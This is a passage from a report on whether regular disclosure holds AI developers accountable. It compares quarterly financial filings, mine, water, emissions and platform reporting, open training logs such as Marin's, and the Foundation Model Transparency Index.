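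The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large American pension funds, opposed the proposal, arguing that investors need to compare companies over the same periods. It cited a 2026 survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, in which 84% of respondents agreed that a mixture of reporting frequencies would make comparison harder. In the same survey, 69% said that information found in a quarterly filing but not in the earnings announcement had affected their view of a company. Readers may therefore learn from the filings even when prices react weakly. The savings from filing less often look modest, since the SEC estimated them at $198,000 a year for each company that switched.

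The council was also concerned that earnings announcements lack the protections that quarterly filings have. An independent accountant reviews each quarterly filing, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. Managers face greater liability for false statements in a filing than in an earnings announcement, and most of the financial data in a filing must be machine-readable.

Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote the British research, made a similar argument in an article that the Council of Institutional Investors quoted. He wrote that voluntary disclosure provides "some of the signal but none of the verification infrastructure". His study had found no sign that companies invest more when they report less often, so he had little reason to expect a benefit that would make up for the lost checking.

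By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the proposal, according to an Ohio State University tracker described in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The campaign website Keep It Quarterly put the total above 200,000 in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of the public, especially when campaigners have urged them to write, and the number of letters is not evidence of whether quarterly reports reduce investment.

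Professional bodies also objected. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the CFA Institute and two other organisations had warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. The CFA Institute had also helped fund the British research. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated the harms.

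### What carries over to AI safety reports

AI developers have no safety equivalent of accounting standards, no auditor who routinely checks their reports against such standards, and no share price that tracks how safe their models are. Their reports are closer to the British statements than to American accounts in lacking such standards and routine audits.

| | American quarterly filing | British quarterly statement, 2007–14 | AI safety report |
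|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the contents | Mostly the regulator | Mostly the company | Mostly the company |
| Auditor's review | Every filing | Rare | No common standard to review against |
| Market price linked to the subject | Share price | Share price | None |

Regular safety reports would probably encourage short-termism less than quarterly earnings reports do, because a written argument about risk puts less pressure on managers than a profit figure. But if a law required regular safety reports and let developers decide what went into them, those that now publish detailed results might cut back, as many British firms did.

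Regulators could prevent this by requiring particular figures, but figures that outsiders can easily rank might create the kind of pressure that American managers faced. A count of serious incidents would probably discourage slow research less than a count of completed goals would, although a company could lower its incident count by failing to look for incidents.

The financial benefits may not carry over to AI developers. Investors accept a lower return from a company when they understand its profits better, so the company gains from informing them. An AI developer that publishes worrying evidence about its own models can expect no comparable reward and might lose customers.

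Once AI developers report regularly, they may be as reluctant to stop as British firms were. They could more easily make the reports vaguer than stop.

In American finance, an accountant has to review each report, so more frequent reports also bring more frequent checks. Rajgopal warned that with fewer reviews, errors would surface later and pile up at the end of the year. An AI developer that moved from half-yearly to quarterly risk reports would gain these extra checks only if it also let outsiders examine the evidence each time.

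## Evidence from public reporting on safety, pollution and online content

AI safety reports are mostly about harm to other people, so reporting by mines, water suppliers, industrial polluters and social media platforms is a closer guide than financial reporting, which is about investors' own money. American mines became safer and drinking water violations fell after new reporting rules took effect. But companies that missed their emissions targets faced few consequences, and European platforms that report almost daily publish figures that contradict one another.

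### Mine safety records in financial filings

American mine operators report injuries and other safety information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posts the records online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that own mines to include their injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual financial reports. These companies must also file a separate report whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach. Almost all of this information was already public, but the law put it where investors would see it.

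Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to make these filings with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but productivity also fell by 0.9%.

Government inspectors issue the citations, and the researchers counted them per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections cannot explain the fall in citations. The injury figures are weaker evidence because they come from the mine operators, who might have recorded fewer injuries once investors were watching. But under-reporting would not explain why inspectors also found fewer violations.

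Investors reacted much more strongly to the filings than to the agency's website. Chicago Booth reported that Christensen and his co-authors called such filings "the billboards of the financial community". When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website, and the typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse.

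The law introduced quarterly, annual and event-based disclosure together, so these results cannot show which of them made mines safer. The evidence on investors comes from the event-based filings. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objected that the rule covers only mine owners registered with the SEC (151 in the study) and imposes costs on them that their competitors avoid.

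Much of what AI developers disclose about safety is also already public, in documents that few investors read. Moving it into financial filings might attract more attention and would expose managers to greater liability for false statements. But the mine filings repeated a government agency's records. No inspectors routinely visit AI developers and write up violations, as they do at mines, so the developers' filings would mostly repeat their own accounts.

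### Yearly reports from water suppliers

In 1996, Congress required American water suppliers to tell customers once a year which contaminants they had found and which legal standards they had broken. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide a report on request. Larger suppliers had to publish the report, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

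Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), they estimated that larger suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the most serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) later extended the work to the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, which followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it, taking account of region, ownership, water source and past violations. Suppliers that had to publish reports averaged about 0.12 health violations a year, or roughly one every eight years. The requirement reduced that by about 0.04, or a third. The improvement began in the first year and lasted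 until the data ended.

Mailing the reports made no clear difference in the main national comparison. In a second analysis, mailing seemed to help but posting online did not, the opposite of the pattern in the first. Baker and colleagues concluded that having to disclose probably mattered more than how it was done.

Customer pressure probably doesn't explain the improvement. Water suppliers are local monopolies, and they sell so little water for drinking that a switch to bottled water would barely affect their income. Suppliers in richer areas responded no more than those in poorer ones, and local voting patterns made no detectable difference. Baker and colleagues thought it more likely that staff had learned to run the systems better, though they had no records of what changed inside the suppliers. Suppliers had been reporting violations to the authorities for years, so writing a report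 for customers probably didn't alert them to problems they had overlooked. The head teachers whom Bovens described, who felt more answerable once inspectors' findings were online, may have responded similarly.

The national result depends partly on large suppliers. When the researchers left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed fully for differences in size, they could no longer detect an effect. Government auditors had found that states reported only about 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research had also found that some suppliers chose their samples to avoid detecting violations. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers.

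The researchers tested for one way suppliers could game the figures. Suppliers can kill more microbes by adding more disinfectant, but this can leave behind chemicals that may cause cancer. Violations involving those chemicals did not rise, but they were too rare for the test to be conclusive.

The law sets a limit on *E. coli* in drinking water, and suppliers must state in their reports whether they exceeded it. AI developers write their own danger thresholds and choose most of their own tests, so a reader may finish a long safety report without learning whether the company broke any rule.

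### Emissions targets that went missing

Corporate emissions targets are closer to AI developers' voluntary safety commitments, because the company chooses the goal and deadline and reports its own progress. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened to targets due in 2020. It uses data from CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' yearly climate disclosures, and includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the relevant emissions.

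Of the 1,041 firms with such targets, 61% said they had met them, 8.5% had failed, and the other 31% had stopped mentioning an unmet target before the final results were due. The count excludes firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so the firms in this last group kept filing a report every year but left the target out.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of the 2020 target of Finnair, Finland's national airline, in the company's financial statements for that year, which instead contained new targets for 2025 and 2045.

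Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of the vanished targets they could check would have been missed, although some firms may have had good reasons for dropping a target, such as adopting a more ambitious one. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic was not the main cause.

Companies also said little about outright failure. All twelve firms that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. Journalists covered three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them, and none of the disappearances. In Grossman's theory, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, but people can do that only if they remember what the company promised.

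Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals for firms that missed their targets. With only 88 such firms, they could have failed to detect a small penalty. Yet firms had received better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings after announcing these targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty for missing it.

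FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. After headlines about their missed targets, FedEx's shares fell by about 4% and Kraft Heinz's by about 6%, adjusted for normal market returns. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases cannot establish that the headlines caused the falls, but they illustrate the researchers' concern that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

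Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggested that firms under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, firms elsewhere may have claimed success more loosely, since the study relied on companies' own reports about their targets. However, the researchers confirmed that emissions had fallen further at firms that reported success than at those that reported failure.

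Investors may not even want companies to keep such promises. In a later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), the same researchers examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall after them. Prices fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more. Investors apparently expected serious targets to cost money. They could react the same way to an AI developer's credible promise to delay a profitable model, so shareholders might be the wrong people to enforce it.

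Vague promises are even harder to enforce, because nobody can tell when a company has broken one. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke used a language model to find climate commitments in large companies' annual reports and sort the specific ones from the vague. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), they found that companies backing a voluntary disclosure scheme tended to make vaguer commitments, and that companies with vaguer commitments had faster-growing emissions. These correlations do not establish that joining the scheme made companies' commitments vaguer.

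### Near-continuous reporting by online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act should be the clearest test of whether frequent reporting is enough to make companies accountable. Whenever an online platform removes or restricts a user's content under its own rules or the law, it must send a record of the decision and the reasons to a public database "without undue delay". Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) noted, whereas the database covers individual decisions. The eight largest social media platforms submitted about 630 million records in the second half of 2025.

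The database opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered all 353 million records that the eight platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and found that a significant fraction were inconsistent with one another or with the platforms' own transparency reports.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion records in the database from March to October 2024 to see whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections in June. In their own risk reports, platforms had described measures to protect the elections, with Facebook, Instagram and YouTube describing the most. The researchers found no meaningful change in the records.

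They could not tell whether the platforms had done little or had taken action that the database did not show. For example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, a month before the vote, but gave such general reasons that outsiders could not tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

The European Commission tried to make the platforms' periodic reports more consistent by requiring a common template from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports with the database. One comparison used the number of times a platform had enforced its terms and conditions on its own initiative, which should have been the same in both sources.

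| Platform | Actions recorded in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of the gaps may come from sorting the same actions into different categories. Snapchat's database records included nearly 1.8 million actions in response to complaints about illegal content, while its report listed fewer than 3,000. But sorting can't explain the whole gap, because Snapchat's database records total only about 2.4 million actions across all categories, far below the 19.8 million in its report.

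Platforms that reported promptly did not always report consistently. LinkedIn submitted records every day with almost no delay, and Snapchat was nearly as prompt, but both had some of the largest discrepancies. X was both late and inconsistent. It submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days.

The new template also required platforms to report how well their automated systems identified content that broke the rules. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, of 0.15%. Because most posts break no rules, a system can classify nearly all posts correctly while missing nearly all the rule-breaking ones. A company free to choose its measure could have published only the accuracy figure.

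Platforms left some long-standing problems unfixed despite criticism from researchers. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the data for late 2025. Three researchers worked on both 2026 audits, so the audits are not fully independent, but anyone can repeat the basic comparisons with public data.

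The audits were possible because the law makes platforms report the same activity twice, in formats that a computer can compare. Outsiders could catch similar contradictions if AI developers had to file individual test results as well as summaries. However, both sets of figures come from the platforms, and the database does not identify the posts concerned, so researchers can see that two numbers disagree but cannot find out which is right. The Commission has more power, and several of its formal proceedings against large platforms already involve alleged transparency failures.

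### Why some reports worked better

The water suppliers improved while reporting once a year, but platforms that reported almost continuously left outsiders unsure of basic facts. The comparison is limited because the water researchers measured conduct, while the platform audits mostly measured data quality. Still, reporting frequency does not explain why some of these schemes worked better than others.

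| Reports | Frequency | Who sets the standard | Who produces the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Quarterly, yearly and after serious breaches | Government | Inspectors and mine operators |
| Drinking water | Yearly | Government | Suppliers, under state supervision |
| Emissions targets | Yearly | The company | The company |
| Content moderation | Almost continuous, with periodic summaries | Government for the format, platforms for most of the rules | The platform |

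Mining and water companies could not redefine a violation after committing one, whereas firms with emissions targets could drop the measure altogether. Online platforms had to fill in a standard form, but they interpreted its categories differently, so their reports did not measure the same things.

It also helped when the figures came from an independent source. The mine citations came from inspectors, which makes the fall in citations the most convincing result in these studies. The water figures were less independent, and the evidence that some suppliers manipulated their samples is a reason to treat the estimated improvement with caution.

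Readers with something to lose seem to have mattered in mining, where funds sold shares in companies with serious breaches. People who drank the water had more at stake than the fund managers, but there is little sign that their reactions drove the improvement. Investors in companies with emissions targets also had something to lose, but they worried about the cost of meeting those targets. It therefore matters whether readers gain from safer conduct and whether they have the power to demand it.

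Mine owners and water suppliers were also reporting breaches of existing law, and regulators could respond to these even if the public did not read the reports. AI developers would be in a similar position if a law defined serious incidents, required developers to report each one and let an outside body investigate. For voluntary goals, an outside body could keep a list of every target and its deadline, and ask about any that the next report left out.

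## Evidence from open-source development records

Companies could drop an emissions target without anyone noticing because outsiders saw only the finished reports. Many open-source software projects publish their working records, so outsiders can see failed attempts and changes of plan as they happen. A few AI projects have done this for entire training runs. Their records are more informative than most progress posts, but their known readers are mainly engineers and researchers. The records also contain much more about how a team trained a model than about why it released one.

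### What an open project leaves behind

GitHub, the largest website for open-source work, stores a project's code together with its history. Each saved change, called a commit, records what changed, who changed it and when. People report faults and propose work in public threads called issues. Outsiders can suggest new code through a pull request, which the project's owners discuss and then accept or reject, usually in public.

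When Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met its red-teaming goal, readers learned the result. A development record could also have shown when the work began, which approaches failed and whether anyone had changed the definition of success.

This history is hard to rewrite unnoticed. Git, the software that records it, gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and from the commits before it. If someone alters an old commit, every later identifier changes, and anyone who kept a copy can spot the difference. The dates are less reliable because they come from the developer's computer. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) noted in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* that people could edit the dates to invent long histories of daily work, and excluded accounts with more than 100 impossible dates, such as commits from before GitHub existed.

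### What observers infer

Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues (2012), in *Social Coding in GitHub*, interviewed 24 users and had them describe their latest session on the site. The users took recent and heavy activity as a sign of commitment, and the number of people watching a project as a sign of quality. They inferred what a developer was trying to do from the order of the changes, and read the details of a change to see whether it would affect their own work. Many unanswered pull requests suggested to them that a project's owner was careless.

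People acted on these judgements. Interviewees said that many companies looked at GitHub profiles when hiring, and some project owners gave newcomers the right to change the code after watching their work. People whose software relied on a project monitored it and objected to changes that would cause them problems. If the owner ignored them, these users could copy the code and maintain their own version. Customers of a closed AI developer can leave, but they cannot copy the model and run their own version of it.

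The interviewees often had to ask a developer directly about the reasons for a change or plans for the next one, because neither was clear from the record. Dabbish and colleagues studied what people inferred but did not test whether those inferences were correct.

### Activity for show

Some developers behaved differently because they had an audience. One told Dabbish and colleagues that being watched was "like being on stage, you don't want to mess up". Another made changes less often, and a third felt free to experiment only in a project that few people watched. This resembles Prat's prediction that people whose actions are visible will do what observers expect of them.

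GitHub used to show how many days in a row each developer had contributed. It removed these counters without warning on 19 May 2016, which let Moldon and colleagues compare the behaviour of 433,138 developers before and after. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those started in early 2016 went past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those started a year later. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36% to 32%, which suggests that some developers had been doing the minimum needed to keep the counter going.

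Long streaks were already becoming less common before the counters disappeared, so the removal probably does not explain the whole difference between the two years. But one of the largest drops came just afterward. The researchers doubted that single contributions made to prolong a streak were worth much, though they did not measure code quality.

They also argued that developers had been copying their contacts' streaks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both before and after the change, developers with streaks of at least 32 days were about nine times as likely as chance would predict to have a contact with such a streak.

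Targets affected developers' behavior even without a counter. Many who had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row stopped at almost exactly 100 days. A safety team with a public goal of running a certain number of tests might likewise stop at that number, whether or not the remaining risks justified more.

Popularity is even easier to fake than activity. GitHub users can give a project a star to bookmark or endorse it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that posed as a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency. The researchers suspected that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. Relying on the star count would have misled someone who could have discovered the theft by reading the code.

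### Two logs from 2022

In May 2022, Meta released its large language model OPT-175B along with a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers who supervised its training. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* said the logbook would help other researchers build on the work and disclose how much computing power and human effort the model had needed.

Outsiders also learned things that Meta had not stated. The main logbook referred only to a "cloud", but in a logbook for Meta's smaller models, the same tools had "azure" in their names. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, compared the two and concluded that Meta had rented the computers from Microsoft's Azure service. He also estimated, from the dates and the speed of the chips, that the training had been running for only 52% to 59% of the period.

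A Hacker News commenter replying to nharada noticed that Meta's engineers had changed parts of the training method midway, and suspected that other developers did the same without reporting it.

BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built BLOOM, a model of similar size. According to BigScience (2022), training began on 11 March 2022 on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Anyone could follow its progress on Twitter, download unfinished versions of the model and email questions to the team. For an earlier, smaller model, BigScience copied the raw training log to a public website every hour. These updates were far more frequent than any safety report, but hourly technical measurements are of little use to most policymakers or journalists.

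### A failed training run, step by step

Marin, an open AI project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, has published some of the most detailed records of a training failure. Marin promises to document its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

During training, a model repeatedly predicts pieces of text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but Marin's kept jumping. Marin's retrospective includes enough detail to reconstruct what the team did.

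| Training step | What the team did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 56,400 | Put a tighter limit on gradients, which determine how the model changes | The jumps continued |
| About 72,200 | Limited unusually large changes to the model | The jumps may have become milder |
| About 74,000 to 80,000 | Switched off the second limit by accident | Training became less stable, possibly as a result |
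| 80,000 | Tried to repair the training software's stored data, then tried a different training method | Both worked briefly, then failed |
| 80,000 again | Restarted with a technique called QK-Norm, which stabilises part of the model | The jumps stopped |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | Ran the final phase of training | The team found test questions in the training data and a fault in how it had shuffled the data |
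| 160,000 again | Repeated the final phase with different maths data and better shuffling | The score on a school maths test rose from 54.7 to 69.1 |

The team already knew about QK-Norm but wrote that it had left the technique out partly from "hubris", because a smaller model had trained well without it. Outsiders had also seen the jumps in a chart that Liang posted during training. In its notes from June 2025, Marin recalled that some had said the model was doomed, while people it trusted had thought it would probably be fine. The team carried on until the loss jumped and did not fully recover.

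The team wrote that "we (accidentally) cheated but we cheated badly". The test questions had got into the training data through an old stored copy of a dataset. The team had already changed its software to leave them out, but the computers were still using that copy. Training on test questions normally raises a model's score, but here it seems to have lowered it, because the leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test.

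Marin discovered the problem because the score was about 22 points lower than the weakest comparable model's. A leak that raised the score might have attracted less suspicion. Outsiders can search Marin's training data for such leaks, which they can't do when a company keeps its data private.

The team discarded an attempt at the final phase that had processed 1.07 trillion tokens (pieces of text), about a sixth of the finished model's total. A company could truthfully describe only the successful attempt in a system card, and readers would not learn about the discarded one.

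### How summaries differ from the record

*Training Marin 32B* (2025), a condensed account on the Google Open Source Blog, reports that persistent jumps in the loss appeared at around step 70,000. The longer retrospective shows that the team was already taking countermeasures at step 56,400. Someone who read only the condensed account could think that the trouble started later and that the team had less warning than it did.

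Marin also gave inconsistent figures for the recovery. In its notes from June 2025, it reported that the model took about 6.5 billion tokens to catch up after the restart, but in the retrospective it put the figure at about 10 billion. Marin may have defined recovery differently in each, and the discrepancy has no bearing on whether the repair worked. Marin warned that its write-up of an earlier model might contain minor inaccuracies because the team had written it after the run.

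As far as anyone can tell, these are honest mistakes or simplifications, and readers can investigate them because the original data are public. The model card for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model links each phase of training, including a failed restart, to the discussion on GitHub. AI companies could add similar links to their safety reports, even if only an auditor could open some of them.

Even with the raw record, outsiders still need the retrospective. Without it, they would have to piece together the team's reasons from scattered comments and charts.

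### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Before its largest training runs, Marin now publishes a forecast of how well the model will perform. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that a 129-billion-parameter model had come within 1% of its forecast loss. In August 2026 the team started training a 535-billion-parameter model, with the forecast and a live dashboard open to the public.

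Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, explained in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the team had based its forecast on much smaller runs and expected to beat it by improving the model during training. A team can make a forecast easy to beat by setting it low, but outsiders can examine the smaller runs and judge whether this forecast was too cautious.

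Public forecasts may also encourage caution. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, wrote that a forecast was meaningful only if the team chose a design it expected to behave predictably. The team therefore wanted a larger benefit before adopting a design very different from its earlier ones. It also faced a December deadline, so the forecast was only one reason for caution. This caution could slow research into unfamiliar methods, but predictability is valuable in a powerful AI system.

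Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published all the training data and code for its Olmo 3 model, along with versions of the model from throughout its training, according to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. Researchers with enough computing power can therefore repeat the whole process, which is a stronger check than reading a log.

The practice has also spread beyond language models. In November 2026, a team released a self-driving model with a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) contrasted this with Alpamayo 1, a finished model that Nvidia released while keeping the training data and method private.

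These open projects have less to lose by reporting a setback, and so less reason to hide one, than a company whose customers want the best model available. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) put one of Marin's newest models nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. Dial explained that a model in Marin's position loses value gradually as its quality falls, whereas one meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the leaders.

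### Who reads the logs

Most known readers wanted to learn how to train models. After a teacher recommended keeping a logbook, the person who posted *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* on a forum for students found Meta's "fascinating". Mukherjee, in *QK norm*, explained to other engineers why they might need the technique, using Marin's failure as an example. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, used unfinished versions of Meta's models to study how larger models learn.

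None of these people was trying to hold a developer to account, though the people who warned Marin came closer to doing so. They examined the team's work, criticised it and received a public explanation. In Bovens's terms, they could question and judge the team but could not make it stop. The team also had good reason to listen, because an unstable run would have wasted its own time and computing power. Outsiders who want a company to delay a profitable model cannot count on the company sharing their interest.

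*A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) listed informing policy among the uses of fully open models. Policymakers could learn what is normal practice from the records, then ask better questions of companies that publish less. For example, a regulator who knew about Marin's leaked test questions could ask how a company searches its training data for similar leaks.

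### What the logs leave out

A complete record can be too long for most people to use. Feuer linked to item 10,283 in Marin's list of issues and pull requests, which does not include discussions on the chat service Discord. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives short conclusions for many experiments, with links to the data. Open Athena also offers a tool for asking questions about Marin's records. These aids save time, but a reader who relies on them is again trusting a summary.

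Readers also need expertise to interpret what is reported. A sudden rise in the loss is easy to see on a chart, but even experienced engineers disagreed about whether the rises in Marin's loss were dangerous. A journalist or member of the public would have had no better basis for judging which engineers were right.

Commercial developers have further reasons to keep their records private. A detailed log could save competitors months of work, and Lockwood's discovery about Azure shows how easily small details can reveal something a company has left out. A list of failed safeguards would also help anyone trying to get round them.

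These are reasons to restrict access, but they do not mean that nobody outside the company should see the records. According to *Open source-style collaborative development practices in commercial projects using GitHub*, many commercial teams have adopted practices typical of open-source projects. Closed AI developers may therefore already have similar development records, which they could show to the kind of auditors Brundage and colleagues proposed.

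The most detailed open records also come from models that are unlikely to pose the greatest risks. Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, written by a departing researcher, describes the Olmo models as influential but "far from the frontier in performance". The public has no comparable record for the most capable models.

A company's decision to release a model depends on which test results its leaders saw, whether safety staff objected and how much weight the leaders gave to a rival's launch. Even a perfect training log would not record these factors. To understand the decision, an outsider would need dated versions of the risk assessment, the objections that staff raised and the name of whoever approved the release.

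## What is in the reports AI developers publish

Marin's logs cover a whole training run, including mistakes, but the companies with the most capable models choose which parts of their work to publish. Several groups of researchers have scored these companies' disclosures and found plenty of information about what models can do and how customers may use them, less about risks and safeguards, and very little about training data or harm after release. Some companies also tested many versions of a model and published only the best score.

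### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about a company and its flagship model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, and 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

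A company gets one point for each question on which it has published enough information. The content of the answer doesn't affect the score, so a company that reports high energy use gets the same point as one that reports low energy use. A company can also get a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

Two researchers score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent each company its provisional scores. Companies could correct mistakes or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into responding to the researchers.

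For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers looked up what ten companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the second, published in May 2024, they asked companies to complete a report covering every question. Fourteen did, and the average score rose to 58. On average, the companies disclosed new facts on 16.6 questions. Some of these were modest, such as confirmation that a company had not used human labour to create its training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

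This is good evidence that specific questions can get companies to disclose facts they omit from their ordinary release documents. The second round came only seven months after the first, but Wan and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to the new method, which let companies publish information through the index itself.

In the third edition, the average score fell to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. This edition, from December 2025, is the newest on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It came out before SB 53 took effect and before the first penalties for AI developers under the European Union's AI Act, so companies may have changed what they publish since then.

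### Why the average fell in 2025

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became, because about two-thirds of it came from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies that averaged above 60 dropped out after 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the published figures imply that the average fell only from about 55 to 49.

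The other third is partly due to a harder test. The researchers wrote 55 new questions out of the 100, altered 36 and kept nine. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Anthropic and Mistral also submitted no report in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, more than any other company's. The average for the other eight companies fell by only about two points, because large gains at IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, offset losses at Meta and OpenAI.

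Even so, seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

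### Why the largest developers score in the middle

The researchers have scored five of the largest developers in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

These five companies' scores were 42 points apart in 2023 but only 15 points apart in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggested that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Amazon's rise from 12 to 41 after the first edition fits this explanation. However, the companies also compete over computing power, and several face lawsuits over their training data, so they may want to keep similar information secret. All five belong to an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the researchers knew of no evidence that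 the group coordinates what they disclose.

The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from and what the developer tested. People who use a chatbot at home have little use for this information and seldom ask for it.

High scores are also least common where outsiders might most want information. Wan and colleagues observed that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM, by contrast, reported a total cost of about $10 million for the model it submitted.

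### Topics that reports leave out

In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, the problem Marin found in its own records. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked.

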